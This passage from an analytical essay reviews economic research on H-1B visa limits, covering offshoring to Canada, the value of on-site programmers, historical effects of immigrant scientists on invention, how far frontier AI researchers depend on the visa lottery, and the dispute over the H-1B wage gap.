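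They also calculate that four lost H-1B approvals led to about one extra application to Canada. At that rate, 140,000 lost approvals would have produced 35,000 applications, less than half the extra admissions. The two totals may not count the same people, because admissions can include relatives, but other causes probably also contributed to Canada's increase.

Brinatti and Guo then use Canadian tax and immigration records to compare firms. They treat a firm as more exposed if it already employed people of the affected nationalities and its industry relied on the affected occupations. After 2016, the more exposed firms hired more immigrants, sold more and exported more. For the median firm in skilled services, each extra immigrant raised sales by about C$112,000, or 3.2%. Exports accounted for almost 40% of the growth in sales, and some of those exports went to the United States.

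Exposed firms also hired about one additional Canadian for every two additional immigrants, while earnings per Canadian worker fell. Some of these Canadians may have left less exposed firms, so the net gain in jobs for Canadians may have been smaller. The results were similar when Brinatti and Guo excluded multinationals. An American firm's skilled work can therefore move abroad even if the firm has no foreign office, because the worker can take a job with a Canadian competitor.

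Brinatti and Guo use an economic model of migration and trade to estimate the effects on whole countries. The first two columns of the table cover skilled service industries, and the last covers all workers born in the country.

| Change in welfare | Computer scientists | Lower-skilled workers | All workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | −2.9% | +0.9% | +0.2% |
| United States | +0.7% | −0.3% | About zero |

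In the model, American computer scientists gain because they face fewer competitors at home, but Canadian exports offset part of that gain. Without international trade, the gain would be up to 25% larger. This estimate is essentially unchanged in *Third-Country Effects of US Immigration Policy*, a January 2026 presentation by Brinatti and Guo. If the model is right, these workers keep most of their protection even when work moves to Canada.

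The 2017 denials may be a poor guide to what would happen at the companies closest to frontier AI. Hemmadi (2019), in *U.S. rejecting H-1B visas at record levels*, reports that denial rates at Facebook, Google and Microsoft stayed between 1% and 2% in fiscal 2018. The memo on clients' offices mainly affected business services firms. Canada also had room for the newcomers, because it set no numerical limit on skilled immigrants and many of its firms had spare capacity.

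### What the same programmer earns in India and abroad

How much the world loses when a job moves from California to Bengaluru depends on whether the work gets done equally well there. *The Effect of International Migration on Productivity* (Clemens 2012) provides evidence that the loss is large. Michael Clemens obtained the personnel records of a large Indian software company that entered 14,799 workers in the 2007 and 2008 visa lotteries. Before the draw, the company had assigned the eventual winners and losers to the same client teams, so chance decided which of them could go to the United States.

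By June 2009, winners of the 2007 lottery earned on average $12,641 a year more than losers and were about 22 percentage points more likely to be working outside India. Dividing the first number by the second gives the effect of working abroad on pay, about $58,200 a year, or roughly a sixfold increase. Adjusted for the cost of living, pay was still two to two and a half times as high.

Clemens estimates that location explains over three-quarters of the pay gap between software workers in India and the United States. The published version of the study, *Why Do Programmers Earn More in Houston Than Hyderabad?* (Clemens 2013), concludes that skill, technology and barriers to selling the product together explain much less than half. Lottery winners who were back in India in 2009 earned only about 3% more than losers in India, so most of the gain came from being abroad rather than from skills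 learned there.

Clemens argues that pay is a reasonable guide to output in this case, because clients paid the company about $75,000 a year more for a worker on site than for one in India. They could have had the work done in India, so they must have thought the worker's presence was worth the extra money. On this reasoning, the world economy loses at least $58,000 a year in output for each programmer who has to stay in India. If so, even a company that replaced every refused visa with a job in India would lose much of the value of the work.

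That conclusion needs some qualification because the workers sent abroad did different tasks, such as high-level design with the client, while their colleagues in India wrote most of the code. A team may need two people on site and gain much less from a third. The $75,000 premium therefore reflects an on-site worker's value when visas are scarce, and it would probably fall if the company could send everyone. The study also covers only one company, and the gap between California and Toronto is presumably much smaller than that between California and Bengaluru.

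Clemens also shows that losing the 2007 lottery made workers 30.5 percentage points less likely to be in the United States two years later. They were 12.5 points more likely to be working for the company in India, 8.9 points more likely to be working for it in a third country, and 9.1 points more likely to have left it. So about three in ten of the workers whom the lottery kept out of the United States went to a third country, even though the company could employ them in India.

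### Companies that cannot offshore

Most of this evidence concerns companies that already had operations abroad. Glennon's data exclude purely domestic firms, and among multinationals that used visas heavily, those already active in more countries responded more. A start-up with eight employees can't easily set up a Canadian subsidiary to employ one engineer, so it is more likely to go without the worker. This fits the finding by Dimmock and colleagues that start-ups raised less money after losing the lottery.

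Offshoring may also help explain why Mahajan and colleagues detect no effect of winning the lottery at firms with 100 or more employees. Large companies have other ways to employ a worker who loses, including the uncapped L-1 visa, which lets a company transfer its own staff to the United States. In Clemens's study, about 7% of the workers who lost the 2007 lottery were in the United States on L-1 visas two years later. At such companies, some of the jobs that move abroad may later move back.

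### Whether the affiliate jobs are the same jobs

Glennon's data show how many people firms employed abroad, but not who they were. A new researcher in Vancouver may be the candidate who lost the lottery, a Canadian with similar skills, or someone on an unrelated project. The hiring was concentrated in research staff and in the home countries of H-1B workers, which suggests that many of the jobs were similar to those that visa limits kept firms from filling in the United States.

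Even if the jobs are identical, the workers may not have had rare skills, because a company that wanted cheaper programmers would also respond to a refused visa by hiring in India. The Congressional Research Service notes that neither Glennon nor Brinatti and Guo address whether employers use the program to hire people with common skills. Both sets of results are therefore compatible with the crowd-out that Doran and colleagues find in small firms. Those firms may replace a lost candidate locally because they have no office abroad.

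### Remote work since 2020

The data end in 2009 for Clemens, 2014 for Glennon and 2018 for the firms that Brinatti and Guo studied, which is too early to show how the spread of remote work might have changed these estimates. In principle, remote work should make offshoring easier, especially for small firms, which can now hire one person abroad without opening an office. Glennon's method would not count that person if they were hired as a contractor, because contractors don't appear in surveys of foreign affiliates.

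However, the programmers in Clemens's study already worked remotely, sharing software across continents every day, and clients still paid $75,000 a year to have someone on site. Clemens cites earlier research on obstacles to remote work, which include time zones, misunderstandings, and worries about data security and intellectual property. Video calls help with misunderstandings but do little about time zones or security. A company that guards its AI models closely may be especially reluctant to let people work on them remotely. Remote work has probably increased the number of jobs that move abroad per refused visa, but these studies don't show by how much.

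### New offices since the $100,000 fee

The September 2025 fee, which the courts have since blocked, gave companies a new reason to hire abroad. The economist Glennon expects offshoring to follow. In an interview for Osmonbekov (2026), *The Trump administration proposes $103,000 fee for H1-B visas*, Glennon said that companies such as Amazon and Microsoft can hire in Canada, India or China, and can build offices in Vancouver or Toronto partly for that purpose. This prediction is based on the earlier research, not on data about what companies did after the fee.

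A direct measurement will take time. The Bureau of Economic Analysis has counted research staff at affiliates only every five years, and the latest count in Glennon's data is for 2014. If it keeps to that schedule, the first count after the fee will be for 2029. Its annual surveys could show a change in total employment sooner, though the fee was in force for less than a year and companies may have waited for the courts before moving anyone.

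The proposed fee of $103,265 might not increase offshoring overall. The Department of Homeland Security argues that demand could still be high enough to fill all 85,000 places. In that case the number of visas would stay the same, but more would go to employers that can afford the fee. Osmonbekov reports that the department expects the fee to have a significant economic impact on 11,051 small businesses, or 76% of the small entities it analyzed. A leading AI laboratory could easily afford the fee and might find it easier to get visas.

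Companies' own statements are weaker evidence than Glennon's comparisons. When Microsoft opened a center in Canada in 2007, news reports described it as a response to US immigration problems. In a 2019 survey by the immigration-services company Envoy, which Glennon cites, 38% of firms were considering expansion to Canada because of its immigration policy, and 21% already had an office there. But companies that want more visas have a reason to say they will leave otherwise, and a firm considering an office may never open one.

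An AI laboratory may open an office in London, Toronto or Bengaluru to sell to local customers, deal with regulators, or recruit people who don't want to move, so an opening after September 2025 doesn't show that the fee caused it. It would be better evidence if the laboratories that depend most on new visas began adding research staff abroad faster than they had before, and faster than laboratories that depend less on them. There are so few frontier laboratories that even this comparison could detect only a large effect.

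## What other immigration shocks show about inventors and countries

Brinatti and Guo found that when the United States refuses a visa, part of the benefit can go to a Canadian competitor. Something similar can happen between two firms in the same American city, but comparing lottery winners with losers misses any effect the visas have on both.

Economists have studied larger shocks to find out what a whole country gains from immigration, such as changes in the visa cap, the immigration quotas of the 1920s, and the flight of scientists from Nazi Germany and the collapsing Soviet Union. These studies compare cities or fields of research instead of firms, and unlike visa lotteries, the shocks don't assign immigrants at random.

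### From one firm to the whole country

Suppose that 100 firms each want one engineer, and that 50 suitable engineers are available locally. The government issues 50 visas by lottery. The winners hire their candidates, and the losers hire the local engineers. Every firm now has one new engineer, so a lottery study would find no effect on employment and complete crowd-out. But without the visas, half the firms would have found nobody, so the visas increased the total number of engineers hired by 50.

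A lottery study can also make the opposite error. Two software firms might each have ten employees in a market that supports 20 jobs. If one wins a visa, takes a customer from the other and grows to 11 employees, the other shrinks to nine. The study would report two extra jobs per visa, although total employment is still 20. Patent counts can mislead in the same way. If both firms are close to the same invention, the visa may only determine which of them patents it.

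Both examples fit one formula:

national effect = W × d + N × s

Here *N* is the number of firms, *W* is the number of winners, and *d* is the gap between winners and losers. The last term, *s*, is the effect of the visas on a losing firm, compared with what would have happened if nobody had received a visa.

| Example | W | N | d | s | National effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losers hire the local engineers | 50 | 100 | 0 | 0.5 | 50 jobs |
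| Winner takes the loser's customer | 1 | 2 | 2 | −1 | 0 jobs |

In the first example *s* is 0.5 because, without visas, each firm would have had an even chance of finding an engineer. *s* also includes ideas that spread from winners to losers. A lottery measures only *d*, so even if Doran and colleagues agreed with Mahajan and colleagues on the effect of winning, the national effect would remain unsettled.

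### Patents in cities that rely on the H-1B

Congress raised the H-1B cap from 65,000 to 115,000 for fiscal year 1999 and to 195,000 for 2001, then let it fall back to 65,000 in 2004. Kerr and Lincoln (2010), in *The Supply Side of Innovation*, used these changes to test whether more visas lead to more patents. They compared 281 US cities from 1995 to 2007, reasoning that the number of visas should matter more in San Francisco, the most dependent city by one of their measures, than in Pascagoula, Mississippi, the least dependent. Their equation is

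ln(patents) = city + year + β(D × ln H) + ε

*H* is the estimated number of H-1B holders in the country, and *D* is the city's dependence on the program, measured in standard deviations. The city and year terms serve the same purpose as in Glennon's equation, so β measures how much faster patenting grew in more dependent cities when the number of visa holders rose.

Patents don't record where an inventor was born, so Kerr and Lincoln used names to identify inventors who were probably Indian or Chinese. When the H-1B population grew by 10%, patents by these inventors grew 1% to 4% faster for each standard deviation of dependence on H-1B workers. Patents by inventors with Anglo-Saxon names, who account for about 70% of the domestic total, changed little or not at all. Total patents grew 0.3% to 0.7% faster. These figures suggest that immigrants added inventions without much effect on the number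 by natives. The H-1B population grew by about 7% in an average year, so the effect on total patents was roughly 0.2% to 0.5% a year per standard deviation.

Congress raised the visa cap during a technology boom and let it drop after the boom ended, and the cities with many foreign engineers also had many technology companies. The effects of the boom could therefore be mistaken for effects of immigration, a familiar weakness of shift-share designs. Having 281 cities helps less than one might think, because they all went through the same boom, slump and few changes in the cap.

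Kerr and Lincoln test for this in several ways. Leaving out computer and communications patents makes the estimates only somewhat smaller. Patenting in 22 Canadian cities did not rise and fall with the US H-1B population. That is evidence against a trend common to both countries, such as rising emigration from India and China, but it doesn't rule out a boom that was stronger in the United States.

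Kerr and Lincoln also admit two problems that these tests don't solve. Their preferred measure of dependence comes from labor condition applications filed in 2001 and 2002, halfway through the period, so a city could count as dependent because it had already boomed. A second measure, from the 1990 census, avoids this problem and gives smaller estimates. The timing is also unclear. When they add visa numbers from earlier and later years to the equation, the results depend too much on the details to show that the patents followed the workers. Their finding may well be right, but a similar result that Doran and colleagues got from changes in the cap disappeared once they adjusted for trends.

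Even a perfect comparison of cities would miss part of the national effect. The year terms remove any effect the visas have on all cities at once, such as when engineers in Tampa start using a tool invented in San Francisco. The comparison can also overstate the gain if some inventors in San Francisco would otherwise have worked in Tampa.

### Cities that lost workers in the 2007 and 2008 lotteries

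A firm that loses the lottery can often hire a foreign worker who already lives nearby, perhaps from another employer, but it is harder for a whole city to make up its losses this way. Peri, Shih and Sparber (2015), in *Foreign and Native Skilled Workers*, therefore used the lotteries of April 2007 and April 2008 to study 238 cities. If they are right about local hiring, comparing cities should reveal losses that comparing firms does not, as in the example with 100 firms.

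The study looked at computer workers, who received about two-thirds of capped visas. For each city, it used labor condition applications to estimate how many new visa workers employers wanted, then subtracted the number who received visas. A year after the second lottery, each unfilled position was associated with about 0.7 fewer foreign computer workers and 0.2 fewer native ones. Native employment would have risen if employers had filled the gap with natives. Native wages showed no clear change.

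However, most of this result does not come from luck. If a city's employers ask for 10,000 visas and the national success rate is 42%, as it was by this study's measure, chance will typically move the city's rate by only about half a percentage point (√(0.42 × 0.58 ÷ 10,000) ≈ 0.005). Peri and colleagues split each city's shortfall into a part that reflects demand for visas and a part that reflects luck, and the demand part varied 12 times as much as the luck part. For the luck part alone, they would expect foreign employment growth to fall by about one point for each point of shortfall, but the standard errors of their estimates were 4.8 points or more. In the 30 cities with the largest shortfalls, there is weak evidence that bad luck reduced foreign employment and no sign that natives gained.

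The figures of 0.7 and 0.2 are therefore mainly shift-share estimates and have a weakness common to that method. Native employment growth was already related to a city's dependence on visas before the lotteries, and Peri and colleagues can only adjust for that earlier growth.

The implied totals look too high as well. Peri and colleagues calculate that the shortfall eliminated 207,627 foreign computer jobs nationwide, but only about 150,000 petitions, in all occupations, lost the two lotteries. Some of the unfilled positions probably never led to a petition, and the more dependent cities may have been losing jobs for other reasons as the recession began. The study is reasonable evidence that natives did not fill the missing jobs in large numbers. I have much less confidence in its estimate of jobs lost per visa.

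### Chemists who fled Nazi Germany

The studies of visa numbers cover typical H-1B workers, many of whom do routine programming. The best evidence on exceptional scientists is historical, and the estimated effects are far larger.

In April 1933 the Nazi government ordered the dismissal of Jewish civil servants, who included university professors. Of 535 academic chemists in Germany and Austria, 93 eventually lost their posts, and 26 of those later worked in the United States. *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) compares what happened to American patenting in 60 classes of technology where these émigrés held patents with what happened in 106 classes where only other German chemists did. It leaves out the émigrés' own patents.

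After the dismissals, US inventors obtained about 75 more patents a year in each émigré class than expected from the comparison, a 31% increase. The published version (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2014) reports the same percentage.

The émigrés might have moved into fields that were about to grow anyway. To address this, Moser and colleagues predict the émigré fields from the patents that dismissed chemists had obtained before 1933, when none of them could have been choosing fields with an American career in mind. The estimate then rises to 71%, possibly because prejudice kept the émigrés out of the most promising work. The chemical company Du Pont, for instance, turned down the biochemist Carl Neuberg for looking too Jewish.

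The extra patents came mainly from people new to these fields, most of whom had never patented in any of the 166 classes. Inventors already working in them did not become more productive, so a study that followed only the émigrés' established American colleagues would have missed the gain.

The 26 chemistry professors are unlikely to have caused the whole gain, so dividing it by 26 would overstate each one's effect. An extra 75 patents a year in each of 60 classes makes about 4,500 a year, with some double counting because a patent can belong to several classes. More than 133,000 German Jewish refugees had reached the United States by 1944, and younger chemists among them worked in the same fields as the professors. The estimate probably includes part of their contribution.

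The result is also sensitive to earlier trends. When Moser and colleagues let each class follow its own pre-1933 trend, many of the yearly estimates are no longer distinguishable from zero. They acknowledge that the main figures may be too high. I find the direction of the effect convincing, because it is the same under two ways of defining the exposed fields, but I am not convinced of its exact size.

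### Scientists kept out by the quotas of the 1920s

Congress did roughly the opposite in 1924, when it limited yearly immigration from each country to 2% of the number of people from that country living in the United States in 1890. This shut out most would-be immigrants from eastern and southern Europe. The law exempted professors and students, but the number of them who came also fell.

Moser, Parsa and San (2025), in *Immigration and Innovation*, estimate that American science had lost 1,164 eastern and southern European scientists by 1956, including 568 in the physical sciences. They assume that, without the quotas, arrivals from these regions would have kept pace with those from northern and western Europe. This assumption is questionable for the 1930s, when refugees from Nazi Germany added to the northern and western European arrivals.

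To measure the effect on invention, they sorted researchers into fields using keywords from scientific publications. In 332 fields of physical science, researchers based in eastern or southern Europe had published before the quotas, and in 314 they had not. Patenting by US scientists followed similar paths in both groups until 1924. Afterwards it was 29% lower in the 332 exposed fields, relative to the others, and the gap lasted into the 1950s. The paper's conclusion puts the loss at "roughly two thirds", but the detailed results show a loss that large only in the most exposed fields, and only when years without patents are left out.

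The missing scientists would have obtained very few of the lost patents themselves. Before the quotas, the exposed fields produced 165 patents a year and the others 188. Between 1925 and 1954, the exposed fields produced 847 a year and the others 1,784. Had the old ratio held, the exposed fields would have produced about 1,570 a year, so roughly 21,700 patents were lost over 30 years. If the 568 missing physical scientists had patented as often as eastern and southern European scientists had before, they would have obtained only 1,331 of them.

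Moser and colleagues attribute most of the rest to lost collaboration. Scientists who were already in the United States before 1924 patented about 10% less if they worked in an exposed field. The career of the mathematician Paul Erdős shows how this could happen. US scientists made up 60% of his new co-authors until 1954, when the US government denied him re-entry, and 24% from then until it let him back in 1963.

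Still, 21,700 patents is about 38 for each of the 568 scientists, and 36 of those would have been other people's. That is a lot to attribute to missing colleagues, and something else may have hurt the same fields. War and genocide destroyed much of eastern European science, which would have deprived American researchers of ideas and co-authors regardless of US law. This can't explain how the gap began, since the gap was already clear by about 1930, but it may help explain why it was widest around 1949.

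Canada had no such quotas, and patenting by its scientists shows no comparable decline in the exposed fields. Moser and colleagues present this as evidence against other explanations. But only about 2,600 of the 82,094 scientists in their directory worked in Canada. Most fields there probably had no patents in a typical year, so a real decline would have been hard to see.

### Soviet mathematicians and the limited number of posts

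If American scientists suffer when foreign colleagues stay away, they ought to benefit when foreign colleagues arrive. Among mathematicians the reverse happened. Borjas and Doran, in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, studied the emigration that followed the end of the Soviet Union. (Kirk Doran is also an author of the lottery study that found crowd-out.)

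Soviet and American mathematicians had worked for decades with little contact and had specialized in different fields. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers for every American one in integral equations, but only 0.06 in statistics. None of them had chosen a field expecting the border to open. Then 1,051 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, 336 of them to the United States, where about 29,400 mathematicians had been active. From 1992 to 2008, the newcomers published on average 20 more papers each than the Americans did.

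Borjas and Doran compare American mathematicians whose research overlapped heavily with Soviet work to those whose research did not. The first group became less productive. They were less likely to write a major paper and more likely to move to a lower-ranked university or stop publishing. The output that American mathematicians lost was about equal to what the émigrés added, so there is no evidence that the total grew much.

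This happened even though the Americans learned from Soviet research. The share of their citations that went to it roughly tripled. Persi Diaconis, then at Harvard, found a Soviet visitor who could help with a problem he had been unable to solve for 20 years. But mathematicians also need a job that leaves time for research and a journal that will publish the results, and both were in limited supply. In the 1991–1992 hiring season, citizens of eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union took 13% of new faculty jobs. Unemployment among new mathematics PhDs reached 12% in 1991.

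To see how such limits produce displacement, suppose a country has 100 research posts. Each holder writes two papers a year, and people without a post write none. Ten émigrés then arrive who each write three papers a year.

| What can expand | Papers by natives | Papers by émigrés | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the émigrés arrive | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Posts and journals | 200 | 30 | 230 |
| Journals only | 180 | 30 | 210 |
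| Neither | 170 | 30 | 200 |

If the number of posts is fixed, ten natives lose theirs to émigrés, and the country gains only the difference between an émigré's output and a native's. If journals also print no more than 200 papers, the total can't rise, however good the newcomers are. Borjas and Doran find signs of both limits when they compare countries. The effect on local mathematicians depended on how many émigrés arrived and how closely the country was tied to the international journals.

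The last row of the table is also hard to interpret, because the number of papers can't measure an increase in knowledge when journal space is fixed. Better papers may have replaced weaker ones, in which case mathematics gained even though American mathematicians lost. The losses themselves may not have come from immigration. Soviet mathematicians were strongest in differential equations, while the most popular American fields were statistics and operations research. If demand shifted toward statistics and operations research during the 1990s, Americans in the Soviet fields would have fallen behind without any immigration.

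The contrast with chemistry suggests that the setting matters more than the immigrants' talent. The patent office doesn't limit how many patents it grants, and a company can create a research job whenever it expects the work to be profitable. The newcomers who followed the émigré chemists into their fields therefore had somewhere to work, unlike many young mathematicians in 1991.

### Inventors who died early

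For a more recent period, *The Contribution of High-Skilled Immigrants to Innovation in the United States* (Bernstein, Diamond and colleagues, 2023) matched patents to a database with part of each person's Social Security number. The first five digits show when the government issued the number. Someone who got one as an adult is probably an immigrant, because people born in the US usually get theirs much earlier. By this method, immigrants made up 16% of US inventors between 1990 and 2016 and produced 23% of patents.

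Bernstein and colleagues use the early deaths of inventors as the shock. They compare people who had shared a patent with an inventor who died to similar people who had not lost a co-inventor. Such deaths are close to random from the survivors' point of view. *The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration* (Kermani and McQuade, 2025) gives the latest results; Timothy McQuade is an author of both papers. Co-inventors' output fell by about 16% after an immigrant's death and by about 9% after the death of a US-born inventor. The decline was gradual and lasted for years.

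Bernstein and colleagues raise immigrants' share of US innovation from 23% to 32% by adding the estimated benefit to American collaborators. Bernstein, Diamond and colleagues (2022) originally put the share including that benefit at 36%.

The estimated effect of a death is more reliable than the 32%. A death ends a working partnership, and the survivor loses shared knowledge that took years to build. Refusing a visa to someone who has not yet arrived doesn't cause that loss, and the person who would have worked with the immigrant may find another partner. The comparison also covers only collaborators, so the 32% includes the gains immigrants bring to the people they work with but no losses to anyone else. In mathematics, the people who lost out were competitors for the same jobs and journal pages, and a study of co-authors would have missed most of them. Inventors are also not randomly assigned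 to work with immigrants, so the gap between 16% and 9% may partly reflect the kinds of projects immigrants join.

Kermani and McQuade also describe evidence that, three years after starting, companies founded by immigrants and natives together had 23% more employees than companies founded by natives alone. Capable people may be more likely to form mixed teams, which could explain the gap, so the researchers used year-to-year changes in the share of immigrants in the founders' degree programs, which affect whom students meet. The estimate rose to 44%. But a change in a program's intake could also alter its teaching or reputation, and then the founders would differ in more than their choice of partner.

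### How large the national effect could be

None of these studies measures the effect of skilled immigration on a whole country, because there is no otherwise identical country to compare it with. As a rough guide to the scale, Kerr and Lincoln estimate that 65,000 additional visas would enlarge the US science and engineering workforce by about 1.2%, a little under half of its usual annual growth.

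If the newcomers displaced nobody and were as inventive as the average scientist or engineer, innovation would also rise by about 1.2%. By Bernstein and colleagues' figures, immigrants make up 16% of inventors but account for 32% of innovation, twice the average per person, which would imply an increase of 2.4%. That assumes the extra visa workers would resemble immigrants who already hold patents, and most H-1B workers don't. If research jobs were as limited as they were in mathematics, the gain could be close to zero.

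I think the most likely value is below 1.2% for visas issued by an ordinary lottery, because so many go to people whose jobs don't involve inventing. The historical studies suggest that the effect per person could be many times larger for a small group of outstanding scientists, if employers can create jobs for them and for the people who follow them into their fields.

The United States can gain from an immigrant without an equal loss to the country the immigrant left. After the United States imposed immigration quotas in the 1920s, some eastern European scientists went to Palestine instead and helped build universities there. Kermani and McQuade report that 33% of skilled migrants in more recent employment records, covering 180 countries, returned home within five years. Those who returned from the United States to emerging economies earned about 8% more than similar colleagues who had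 never left, and about 13% more if they had spent at least five years in the United States. Their higher pay suggests that they brought back useful skills.

Immigrants can also spread ideas abroad without moving home. Immigrant inventors in the United States are twice as likely as US-born ones to work with inventors abroad, and foreign inventors cite their patents more often. Some of what immigrants add to American research therefore reaches other countries, so immigration increases America's lead by less than it increases its output.

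## How closely H-1B workers resemble frontier AI researchers

Lottery studies measure what a firm gains from a typical H-1B worker, but the history of émigré scientists suggests that an outstanding researcher can matter many times more. Whether the lottery results apply to frontier AI depends on their external validity, which is how well a result found for one group, place and time holds for another.

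The typical H-1B lottery winner is a programmer. *The H-1B Wage Gap, Visa Fees, and Employer Demand* (Borjas, 2026) describes 343,606 workers who got capped visas through the lotteries for fiscal years 2021 to 2024. They were 32 years old on average and earned about $113,000 in 2025 dollars. Of these workers, 38% were software developers, nearly half worked in computer systems design, and only about one in 20 had a doctorate. The visas went to 46,169 employers, and the median employer hired one visa worker over the four years.

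### About one AI worker in every 90 approvals

The Economic Innovation Group's *H-1B Workers are Critical for AI Dominance* counts 1,043 AI workers among the H-1B approvals for fiscal year 2024, or 1.12% of the total. The group, a think tank that wants the government to allocate visas by wage, identified 811 of these workers by job title. The other 232 had technical jobs at small companies that specialize in AI.

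This method probably misses some of the most relevant people. Because the employer test covers only small companies, it would not count an engineer who trains large models at Google under the title "software engineer", though someone with an AI title at an insurance company presumably would be counted. The count also leaves out university researchers, whose visas have no cap.

The group estimates that AI jobs make up only 0.06% of US employment, so they are far more common among new visa workers than in the workforce as a whole. It also estimates that H-1B workers hold 4.3% of American AI jobs. That figure assumes that every visa worker stays six years. It also depends on the total number of AI jobs, and the group lists estimates of that total ranging from about 40,000 to 285,000.

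A looser definition of AI work gives a different impression. More than 80% of the applications for new H-1B workers at Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft in fiscal 2025 were for occupations connected to AI, according to Telecomlive's *H-1B workers dominate AI-related hiring at Amazon, Google, Meta and more*. That figure comes from the National Foundation for American Policy (2026), which counts software developers as connected to AI. Software developers accounted for 60% of Amazon's applications, and computer and information research scientists for only 7%. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, includes only jobs that require specialized knowledge and contribute directly to the technical development of AI systems. That definition is closer to what a forecast of frontier AI needs, but visa records show only job titles and occupations,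 not the work people actually do.

The leading laboratories account for a tiny part of the program. Business Today (2026) reports that the Department of Labor certified 59 labor condition applications for Anthropic and 63 for OpenAI from January to March 2026, up from 10 and 20 a year earlier. The U.S. Department of Labor's *LCA (H-1B, H-1B1, and E-3) Temporary Specialty Occupations Program* (2026) counts 115,054 certified applications in all, including those for two smaller visa programs, so the two laboratories filed about one in every 940. Some of these applications cover renewals or people moving from another employer, so they don't show how many candidates the laboratories entered in the lottery.

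With so few AI workers among the winners, a lottery study reveals almost nothing about them. If they make up a share *s* of winners, the study estimates

average effect = (1 − s) × effect of other workers + s × effect of AI workers

Suppose each AI worker adds ten times as many patents as any other visa worker. With AI workers' share of visa workers, *s*, at 0.0112, the average would be only 10% higher than if AI workers were no different. None of the lottery studies could have detected a difference that small, and the lotteries of the 2000s took place long before the current kind of AI existed. The studies' results are compatible both with a leading AI researcher being worth far more than an ordinary visa worker and with there being no difference.

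### AI researchers who never enter the lottery

Many AI researchers can work in the United States without winning a lottery. Universities and other exempt employers bring in about 25,000 new H-1B workers a year, according to Borjas, compared with 85,000 under the cap. But the exemption belongs to the employer, so a researcher who first got an H-1B at a university usually has to enter the lottery to move to a company.

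Companies can also recruit people who already hold a capped visa. Borjas reports that 63,865 H-1B workers changed jobs in fiscal 2024, which is three-quarters of the number of new visas under the cap. If OpenAI hires an engineer from Google this way, it relies on a lottery that Google won years earlier. Fortune (2026) reports that companies have been hiring existing visa holders and applying for other kinds of visa to avoid the $100,000 fee.

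Foreign graduates can also start work on Optional Practical Training, a work permit for people on student visas. *Immigrant-Native Wage Gaps and Immigration Tariffs* (Clemens 2026) finds that 42% of lottery winners came from abroad and that the vast majority of the rest switched from a student visa. About seven in ten of those who switched had used the work permit. The Hoover Institution's *Who wins the H-1B lottery?* finds that 71% of winners with a master's degree or higher were students already in the country. The Economic Innovation Group finds that nearly four in five new H-1B workers in AI studied at American universities, compared with 52% of all new H-1B workers.

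The O-1 visa, for people with "extraordinary ability", has no cap. It may be open to a researcher with widely cited papers but not to a gifted graduate with one publication. Clemens finds that very few lottery winners held an O-1 beforehand, perhaps because people who can get one rarely need the lottery.

Permanent residents don't need a work visa, but per-country limits on green cards mean that Indian and Chinese applicants may wait years for one. Kraus (2025), in *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent*, cites a 2021 survey in which 69% of AI researchers in the United States called visa and immigration issues a serious problem for high-quality research. That figure covers every kind of delay and refusal, so it doesn't measure the damage done by the H-1B cap.

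The lottery therefore matters most to people early in their careers, such as a new graduate whose work permit is about to expire or an engineer abroad without the publications for an O-1. It has little effect on professors, established researchers with an O-1, or permanent residents. Lottery records cover only people who entered, so they can't show what share of AI researchers fall into each group.

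### The dispute over a 15.5% wage gap

If employers use the H-1B mainly to save on wages, a firm that loses the lottery misses out on savings rather than expertise. George Borjas, who co-wrote the study of Soviet mathematicians, estimates that these savings are large. Clemens notes that Borjas was a White House economist in 2025 and worked on the H-1B fee, which is partly why the estimate has drawn so much scrutiny.

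Borjas compares the salaries on approved petitions with the earnings of 581,868 US-born graduates in the American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau survey. The equation is

ln(w) = γH + education + age + gender + occupation + area + industry + year + ε

Here *w* is annual pay, *H* is one for a visa worker and zero for an American, and γ is the wage gap. Before adjustment, visa workers earn about 4% more than Americans. But they earn 13.6% less than Americans of the same age, gender and education in the same occupation and metropolitan area, and 15.5% less once Borjas also adjusts for industry. These are differences in logarithms, so 15.5% corresponds to an actual gap of about 14%. Over six years, the employer saves more than $100,000 per visa worker.

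The first version of Borjas's paper, released in February 2026, put the H-1B wage gap at 16%. Ozimek and He, of the Economic Innovation Group, replied that it was only 5.1%. They objected that Borjas had compared the neighborhoods where visa workers worked with the neighborhoods where Americans lived, and had included Americans in government and nonprofit jobs. Borjas accepted both points. His *Revised Version of H-1B Wage Gap Paper Available* lists these changes along with new adjustments for industry and time in the job. His estimate barely changed, partly because adjusting for industry widened the gap.

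They also disagree about inflation. He and Ozimek compare visa workers from the fiscal 2024 lottery with Americans in the 2023 survey, because employers made the wage offers in 2023. Borjas points out that these workers received at least 85% of their first year's pay in 2024, while about half the earnings in the 2023 survey date from 2022. Borjas has the better argument, since prices were rising quickly and wages should be compared in dollars of the same value. He and Ozimek have since acknowledged that the first version did adjust for inflation, though they couldn't reproduce the adjustment.

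Clemens, who examined only the first version of Borjas's analysis, goes further and concludes that visa workers earn slightly more than comparable Americans. The table compares Clemens's analysis with Borjas's revised one.

| Visa workers' pay relative to Americans | Borjas | Clemens |
|---|---|---|
| Same age, gender, education, occupation and area | −13.6% | −7.5% |
| Same industry as well | −15.5% | Not used |
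| Adjusted for time with the employer | −12.6% | −1.2% |
| Adjusted for bonuses, stock and second jobs too | Not estimated | About +6% |

Time with the employer matters because nearly all the visa workers are new hires, while the Americans have been in their jobs for six or seven years on average. Borjas estimates that Americans with more than a year in the job earn 3.7% more than similar new hires, which accounts for 2.9 points of the gap. Clemens estimates that pay rises by about 1.1% for each year with an employer, which accounts for 6.3 points. Clemens's estimate comes from a small survey, and its 95% range is about 0.8 to 11.8 points, so the two estimates are compatible.

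Bonuses and stock are a more serious problem for Borjas's estimate. The petitions record only guaranteed base salary, whereas Americans in the survey report all their wage income. Clemens calculates that the extra income is worth more than 7% of base salary. Borjas found that second jobs don't explain the gap, but he made no adjustment for bonuses or stock. Adding Clemens's 7 points to Borjas's −12.6% shrinks the gap to about 6%.

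Clemens's estimates are also less precise than they look in the table. The −7.5% estimate has a range of −14.4% to −0.6%, which includes Borjas's equivalent figure. With the uncertainty in both steps included, the −1.2% estimate has a range of about −10% to +8%.

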